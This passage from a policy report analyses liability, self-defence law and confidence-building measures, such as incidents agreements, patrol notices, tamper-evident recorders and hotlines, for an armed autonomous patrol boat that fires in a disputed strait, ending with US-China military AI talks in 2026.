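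Pacholska notes that lawyers usually accept a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure but treat a design failure differently. A short circuit that fires the boat's gun might qualify, but a model that has learned to treat every fast-approaching vessel as an attacker looks much more like a design failure, because its behaviour comes from its training. Gaeta doubts that unintended engagements could easily meet the conditions for force majeure.

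Force majeure is a particularly weak defence for out-of-conditions use, because A took the risk when it sent the boat into waters where A had never tested it. If A followed American practice, a senior official would have signed a document accepting any serious or high risk, and A could hardly claim afterwards that the same risk was unforeseen.

The excuse is most plausible if an outsider hacked a well-protected boat after its tests. Even then, B could reply that anyone who fields armed robots should expect attempts to hack them.

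### What the test results can prove

Deeks would require A to show that its mistake was honest and reasonable, so tests done before fielding would become part of its legal defence. A would want to produce its checks on the training data, its trial results and its legal review of the weapon. These records could also hurt A. Tr3ial results from the open sea would do little to show that A took care in the strait, and a tester's unanswered warning about ferries would be strong evidence that it was careless.

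Test results cannot show that nobody ordered the shots, so they help A legally only if B or a court already accepts that the shooting was unintended. A good test record makes a real accident easier to excuse, but as the earlier calculation showed, it also makes a claim of accident less believable.

No treaty sets a minimum test score. According to a 2015 report from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, a weapon might recognise lawful targets 30, 80 or 100 percent of the time in a test, and reviewers can judge only case by case what is good enough. A former adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross has argued for very high confidence, because a commander using an autonomous weapon must judge an attack's lawfulness earlier than usual. Governments have disclosed little about the level they require.

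A single number would also be hard to defend, because fielding a model with the same score can be careful in one place and reckless in another. Suppose A's model misidentifies one harmless ship in 100. If two such ships pass each day, it makes a mistake about every seven weeks, but if 1,000 pass, it makes ten a day. A court applying a standard of reasonable care can take this difference into account, but A can't know before an incident whether the court would consider its testing sufficient.

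### What may B do?

While the boat is firing, B's coastguard is probably allowed to shoot back to stop it, whatever the cause. A strike on A's control station the next day is harder to justify. Lawyers disagree about whether an unintended shot can count as an armed attack. Even if it can, force in self-defence must be necessary, and bombing the control station would not fix a faulty model. Deeks argues similarly that in the poisoned-data case, C should conclude that force is unnecessary if it believes A's explanation.

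The argument works only if C believes A, so A has to contact C immediately and may have to give it access to forensic evidence about the vehicles. In the strait, A would also have to show that the danger was over. If 199 identical boats were still on patrol with their guns unlocked, B could accept that the first shooting was an accident and still fear another.

B has options short of force. If A acted unlawfully, B can demand full reparation and take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally break its obligations to A, such as suspending a trade agreement. But CCDCOE warns that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If A later proved that its mistake was reasonable and therefore lawful, B would have broken the trade agreement without justification. B can avoid this risk with measures that are lawful anyway, such as expelling A's diplomats.

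### Which standard would work better?

Buchan objects to requiring fault mainly because a state's intention or negligence is so hard to prove, which creates loopholes and puts victims at a disadvantage. Making A prove that it took care would help, but A would still choose which classified records to show. In *"Mistakes" In War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) find that people responsible for wartime "mistakes" often escape accountability, although some of the mistakes may be crimes. One of their examples is an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a "tragic mistake". If governments can describe nearly any error as reasonable, the standard will not make them more careful.

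Strict liability would close this loophole, but it could discourage disclosure. Under that standard, if A admits that its weapon fired by mistake, it also admits to breaking the law. A might therefore stay silent or insist that B attacked first, even though B most needs an admission of error if it is to hold back. The objection is strongest when nobody knows whose weapon fired, as may happen under water. It is weaker for the patrol boat, because B has video of it. Once A's responsibility is certain, A has little to lose legally by explaining the fault.

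Separating payment from blame can partly reconcile the two objections. A could owe compensation for any unintended engagement, while a finding that it broke the ban on force would depend on how careful it had been. Pacholska notes that special liability rules already exist for space objects, but there is no general rule for the things a state owns. Such a rule would let A pay the sailors' families within weeks without admitting wrongdoing. The American offer after Flight 655 had a similar purpose, but the United States presented it as a gift, so the families had no right to insist on it.

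## What could states do to make intentions easier to read?

Compensation may help the sailors' families, but it comes too late to affect whether B shoots back. B needs better evidence in the first hours, and A has to arrange for that before anything goes wrong. Diplomats call such arrangements confidence-building measures. These are practices, such as announcing exercises in advance, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. At best, they make some of the four explanations for the shooting harder to believe.

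### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. In May 1967 Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer Walker on two consecutive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and it took effect that day, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*.

The navies agreed to keep well clear of each other and not to aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships. They also promised to use standard signals, give several days' notice of dangerous exercises, exchange information about collisions through their naval attachés, and meet every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

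The agreement set rules for behaviour that the other side could see, which made that behaviour easier to interpret. It did not limit how many ships either country had or where they sailed. An aimed gun might have been ordinary bullying before 1972, but afterwards it broke a rule that both navies usually kept, so a captain had more reason to take it seriously.

The agreement partly worked. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of uncrewed craft in the Indo-Pacific, credits it with reducing the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions. But Soviet warships were still shouldering American ones aside in the 1980s, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

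### Rules for autonomous craft

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested examining a modern version, an "international autonomous incidents agreement", in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), though they did not specifically advocate it. Under the agreement, countries would settle how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet others. They could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and set up a military channel for questions, perhaps with a hotline.

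They point out that navies have regulated autonomy before. Captains in the age of sail were out of contact for long periods, so European states developed prize law, including rules on which ships captains could attack and how to treat the crews. B can't inspect the code of A's boat, just as no one could inspect a captain's mind, but B can watch what the boat does.

Suppose A and B agree that autonomous boats stay 1,000 metres away from crewed ships and never fire first. If A's boats follow these rules on hundreds of patrols and one then shoots at the coastguard, B can be fairly confident that A did not design its boats to shoot at approaching ships. The remaining explanations are a special order, a malfunction, use outside the boats' intended conditions, and interference. A could still follow the rules for years and then break them on the day it wants the islet. The rules reveal little that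 B would not learn anyway by watching the boats.

The never-fire-first rule comes from Horowitz and Scharre, who think it could be stable if everybody adopted it. It could also have prevented the exchange between A's boat and B's armed escort, provided the agreement counted warning shots as firing first. Otherwise each navy would program its own definition of firing first, and the two machines could produce different results for which side had started the exchange.

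States stop following rules that are too dangerous to obey. Prize law required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to gunfire from their targets, and in the First World War the rule gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. A navy could more easily follow such a rule with an uncrewed boat, because it can accept the risk of the boat being hit first.

### Keeping armed boats out of the strait

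A and B could instead declare the strait off limits to armed autonomous craft, which would prevent the shooting if both obeyed. If one of A's armed boats turned up anyway, A could not call it a routine patrol. A would have to say that the boat had strayed, that somebody had hijacked it, or that A had broken the agreement.

A could falsely claim that a navigation fault had carried the boat into the zone. B would be more likely to believe this if the boat had drifted across the line at two knots than if it had driven straight to the islet. The zone reveals little about A's technology, but it keeps A from using its boats where it most wants to.

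A zone would help most in disputed waters, but Horowitz and Scharre warn that governments are least likely to agree on one there, because staying out can look like giving up a claim. The agreement could state that it does not affect either country's claim. Governments often use such clauses, though they may not satisfy nationalist politicians.

### Announcing patrols and marking boats

If A won't stay out of the strait, it could at least announce when and where its boats will patrol, whether they may fire without an operator, and whom to call about them. A could not then claim that an announced boat had strayed there. If A had never tested the boat in the strait, the notice would also be evidence that it chose to take that risk.

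The absence of a notice might be more informative. Suppose, as before, that a shot is equally likely to be ordered or accidental. Suppose also that A announces 95 percent of the patrols on which accidents happen, but only half of those on which it plans to shoot, because it wants those shots to be a surprise.

| The boat that fired | Ordered | Accident | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A had announced it | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 34 percent |
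| A had not announced it | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 91 percent |

These numbers are invented. A calculating A would announce every patrol, including the one on which it meant to shoot. B could then learn nothing about A's intent from a notice, but smugglers and B's navy would still learn where the boats were going to be.

Markings have a similar weakness. A could fit its boats with a light or radio signal that shows whether a person or the software is in control. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. But the pilot is showing real missiles, whereas A could switch the light to show either state. If A wanted to pass off an ordered shot as an accident, it would first set the light to "autonomous". B would learn more from a "remote control" signal, because A would have little reason to fake it. In that case a person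 probably fired, although a hacker might have set the light.

A light that accurately signals that A's boat is autonomous can still mislead. Horowitz and Scharre note that operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated systems, and a foreign coastguard would know even less about what "autonomous" meant on A's boat.

A distress signal may be more useful. CNAS recommends a way for uncrewed craft to indicate that their owner has lost control of them. Ships that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require already show a similar signal, two red lights one above the other. If A's boat had shown such a signal for ten minutes before it fired, B would have good reason to suspect a malfunction or a hacker. A could fake the signal before an attack, but the coastguard would probably respond by keeping its distance, which would spoil the attack. The main drawback is that an enemy could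 also use the signal to see when its jamming has worked.

### What can the other side check?

CNAS argues that agreements between countries that distrust each other should cover things they can verify. Applied to the strait, its lists look roughly like this.

| B can often check | B cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| The boat's position, speed and course | How many boats A has sent |
| Whether it carries a visible gun | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |
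| Its lights and markings | Whether a person or software is in control |
| What it broadcasts, by comparison with radar | Which state owns or controls it |
| Whether it follows the rules in routine encounters | What it will do if somebody attacks or crowds it |

The last row is awkward, because B most wants to know about the cases that it can't check.

The study looked ahead as far as 2039 and assumed that China and the United States would remain rivals without going to war. It recommends starting with a declaration by the United States and its allies, which would not need Chinese consent, followed by small additions to existing US-Chinese maritime agreements and then a fuller set of rules. The rules would include radio frequencies for communication between uncrewed and crewed craft, and a promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors or interfere with control links. If B made that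 promise and kept it, A would have a harder time blaming B's jamming for the shots.

Both sides could suspend most of the measures at any time. CNAS acknowledges that governments may therefore set them aside in a serious crisis, but it hopes that using them in normal times will make such a crisis less likely.

### A hotline and a duty to explain

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. India and Pakistan also have a hotline, but India still took two days to explain its stray missile publicly in 2022. A hotline is therefore not enough, and the state whose weapon fired should also have a duty to call.

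The first call should contain only what A can establish quickly, since the hasty and inaccurate American account of Flight 655 did lasting damage. Within an hour, A could confirm that the boat was its own, say whether it knew of any order to fire, list the positions of its other boats and lock their guns. It should also say that it doesn't know the cause yet. A second report, perhaps after three days, could cover what investigators had found.

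Horowitz notes how hard it is to show that something was an accident when software is involved. Talking alone won't solve this, because A would make the same call if it had ordered the attack. But if A says a hacker has taken over four boats, gives their positions and invites B to sink them, interference or a malfunction becomes much more likely. A government that had ordered the attack would be reluctant to lose the boats, unless they were cheap and had already served their purpose.

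By making the call, A would reveal some secrets to B, namely where the boats were and how long headquarters took to notice that one of them had fired.

A duty to call also makes silence more informative. If A has promised to call within an hour and hasn't called after six, B can reasonably become more suspicious, though A's officials may still be arguing about who is allowed to make the call.

### Recorders that reveal tampering

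The boat could carry a recorder that stores its camera images, the model's classifications, the commands it received and the software version. A could edit the record before handing it to B, but a standard computing technique can make such edits detectable.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if somebody alters even one character. Each new fingerprint covers the latest entry and the fingerprint before it:

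hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint after n entries. Suppose the boat sends its latest fingerprint to a neutral country every minute. The fingerprints reveal practically nothing about the contents. After the shooting, A gives the neutral country the entries for the five minutes around it, and can keep the rest of the log to itself. Experts there recalculate the fingerprints, starting from the last one they received before those five minutes. If A has deleted a command to fire, the recalculated fingerprints won't match the ones the boat sent.

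A recorded command to fire would be strong evidence that somebody ordered the shots, either someone at A's headquarters or someone who had broken into the system. If there was no command and the model had classified the ship as an attacker, it would be more likely that the system had malfunctioned or been used in conditions it wasn't tested for. Investigators could then compare the recorded weather and traffic with A's test reports to decide between the two. They might still not know why the model made its mistake.

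Fingerprints show that nobody changed the entries later, but not that the entries were true or complete. A could send its order over a radio that the recorder doesn't cover, or build the order into the software before the patrol. To make this harder, inspectors would need to examine the recorder and software before the boat sailed, which few navies would accept. Even five minutes of data could expose some of the boat's weaknesses.

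The data also have to survive and reach somebody who will share them. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people aboard. The Soviet Union said the airliner was on a spy mission, and it secretly recovered and hid the flight recorders. After Russia handed them over in 1993, international investigators concluded that the crew had probably made a navigation error. If B sank A's boat and recovered its recorder, B might hide it too. To guard against this, the boat could send encrypted copies of its data to the neutral country, and A could promise in advance to release the key after any shooting.

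### Publishing how the boat was tested

Armed forces could also publish how they test military AI without publishing the results. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with legal reviews of weapons, a practice the United States promotes without sharing its reviews of particular weapons. A published policy is easy to fake, because A could describe an excellent process and then skip it. B would also learn little from it about why a particular boat fired.

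A list of tested conditions would be more useful to B. If A had announced that it tested the boat only on the open sea and by day, a shot in the strait at night would be out-of-conditions use, and A could hardly call it a simple malfunction. A could lie by adding the strait to the list, but then it could not use the excuse that the boat had never been tested there. An enemy could also use the list to choose when to approach, for example in fog.

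Publishing actual results reveals more secrets, and as the earlier calculation showed, good results can make an honest claim of accident harder to believe. Another drawback, according to Horowitz and Scharre, is that promoting good testing may help a rival learn to build more reliable weapons. B would probably still want A's boats to work properly in peacetime, but it would want them to malfunction in a war.

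### Keeping nuclear launch in human hands

A false alarm matters most when nuclear weapons are involved. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that nuclear powers agree to keep every launch decision under human control, which would rule out automatic retaliation. They also consider banning uncrewed submarines and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons.

If rivals believed such a promise, they could largely rule out a launch by a computer acting without human approval, so a launch would look even more like an order. Better testing has the same effect. The promise is still worth making because it would prevent some accidental launches, but nobody can easily verify it, and a human who approves a launch may be relying on a faulty AI warning.

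A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may also want automatic retaliation. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might therefore be more tempted by automation than the United States. If Horowitz is right, such states are the least likely to make promises about automation, even though their promises would matter most.

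In the patrol boat example, A could promise never to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. B would then have less reason to fear that another approaching boat carried them, though the promise would not explain the shots at the coastguard. To prove it was keeping the promise, A would have to let inspectors aboard. According to an expert whom CNAS interviewed, even making the promise might conflict with the American policy of not discussing whether particular ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons.

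In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement created no inspections. Horowitz cites it as evidence that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. Horowitz writes that Britain and France have also said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions.

### Can rules work for software?

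Arms-control inspectors can count missiles and even tell similar ones apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable physical test, and that methods for interpreting neural networks are not yet good enough to convince everybody. Altmann and Sauer also warned that A could change its software minutes after an inspection.

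An incidents agreement doesn't need to count anything, because a rule about distance applies to every software version and the other state can see whether a boat follows it. This works well for routine behaviour but not for rare events. By the rule of three, 500 patrols without a wrongful shot are compatible with a wrongful-shot rate of up to 0.6 percent per patrol, and an overnight software update can make that record out of date.

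Another objection is that openness exposes weaknesses. Horowitz worries that disclosure could reveal what a system can do or help a rival improve its own. CNAS adds that a rival may deliberately provoke an uncrewed craft to see how it reacts. States can limit the damage by disclosing rules of behaviour beforehand and data only after an incident. Horowitz would start by sharing technology that improves safety without improving performance, like the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. But he admits it is unclear how this would work for AI.

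Rivals may also refuse to answer calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CNAS thinks China treats military contacts as a reward for good behaviour, although they are most useful when relations are bad. Regular test calls between junior officers might help, because the officers wouldn't need a minister's permission to answer. A could also send its first report by several routes and publish the part that isn't secret.

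These measures don't stop a government that wants a confrontation. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed and collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and CNAS doubts that any agreed rules would have prevented it. Agreements can still limit the harm. When Indian and Chinese troops clashed on their disputed border in 2020, they fought mostly with fists and clubs, which CNAS attributes partly to earlier agreements on weapons there.

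### What exists now

The United States and China still have no dedicated agreement on autonomous incidents. They have had regular maritime safety talks since 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014, although dangerous encounters have continued. Officers reviewed these rules in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The short Chinese account does not mention uncrewed craft. CNAS thinks the existing rules need amending to cover uncrewed ships.

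A reported near miss in 2026 shows why decision aids need attention too. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 虎嗅网, relays a CNN report that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst found the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment. If troops had boarded the ship, China would have correctly concluded that they were acting on orders, but it would not have known that the orders were based on a chatbot's error.

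Within days of the CNN report, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents during Xi's September visit to Washington. They also agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, but the quoted passages don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. 虎嗅网 describes the channel as still a concept, with the two sides disagreeing about who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the talks for the United States. If A and B copied this arrangement, an admiral who had lost control of a boat might first have to find out whether to use the AI channel or the navy's.

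The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that officials met on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels. In mid-November, Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), a Russian news report, relayed the South China Morning Post's account that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the negotiations. Neither government appears to have announced a signing since.

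Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, as covering "major military" actions. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

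The narrower version might not affect a boat like A's, because a routine patrol is hardly a major operation and a human sends the boat out. Even the broader version could mean anything from approving each shot to approving the patrol.

Wider agreements have not filled the gap. About sixty countries have endorsed the non-binding Political Declaration, and the Geneva conference in November failed to open treaty negotiations. Horowitz notes that an international commission on military AI has proposed legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command and control, but the commission can't impose them on governments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
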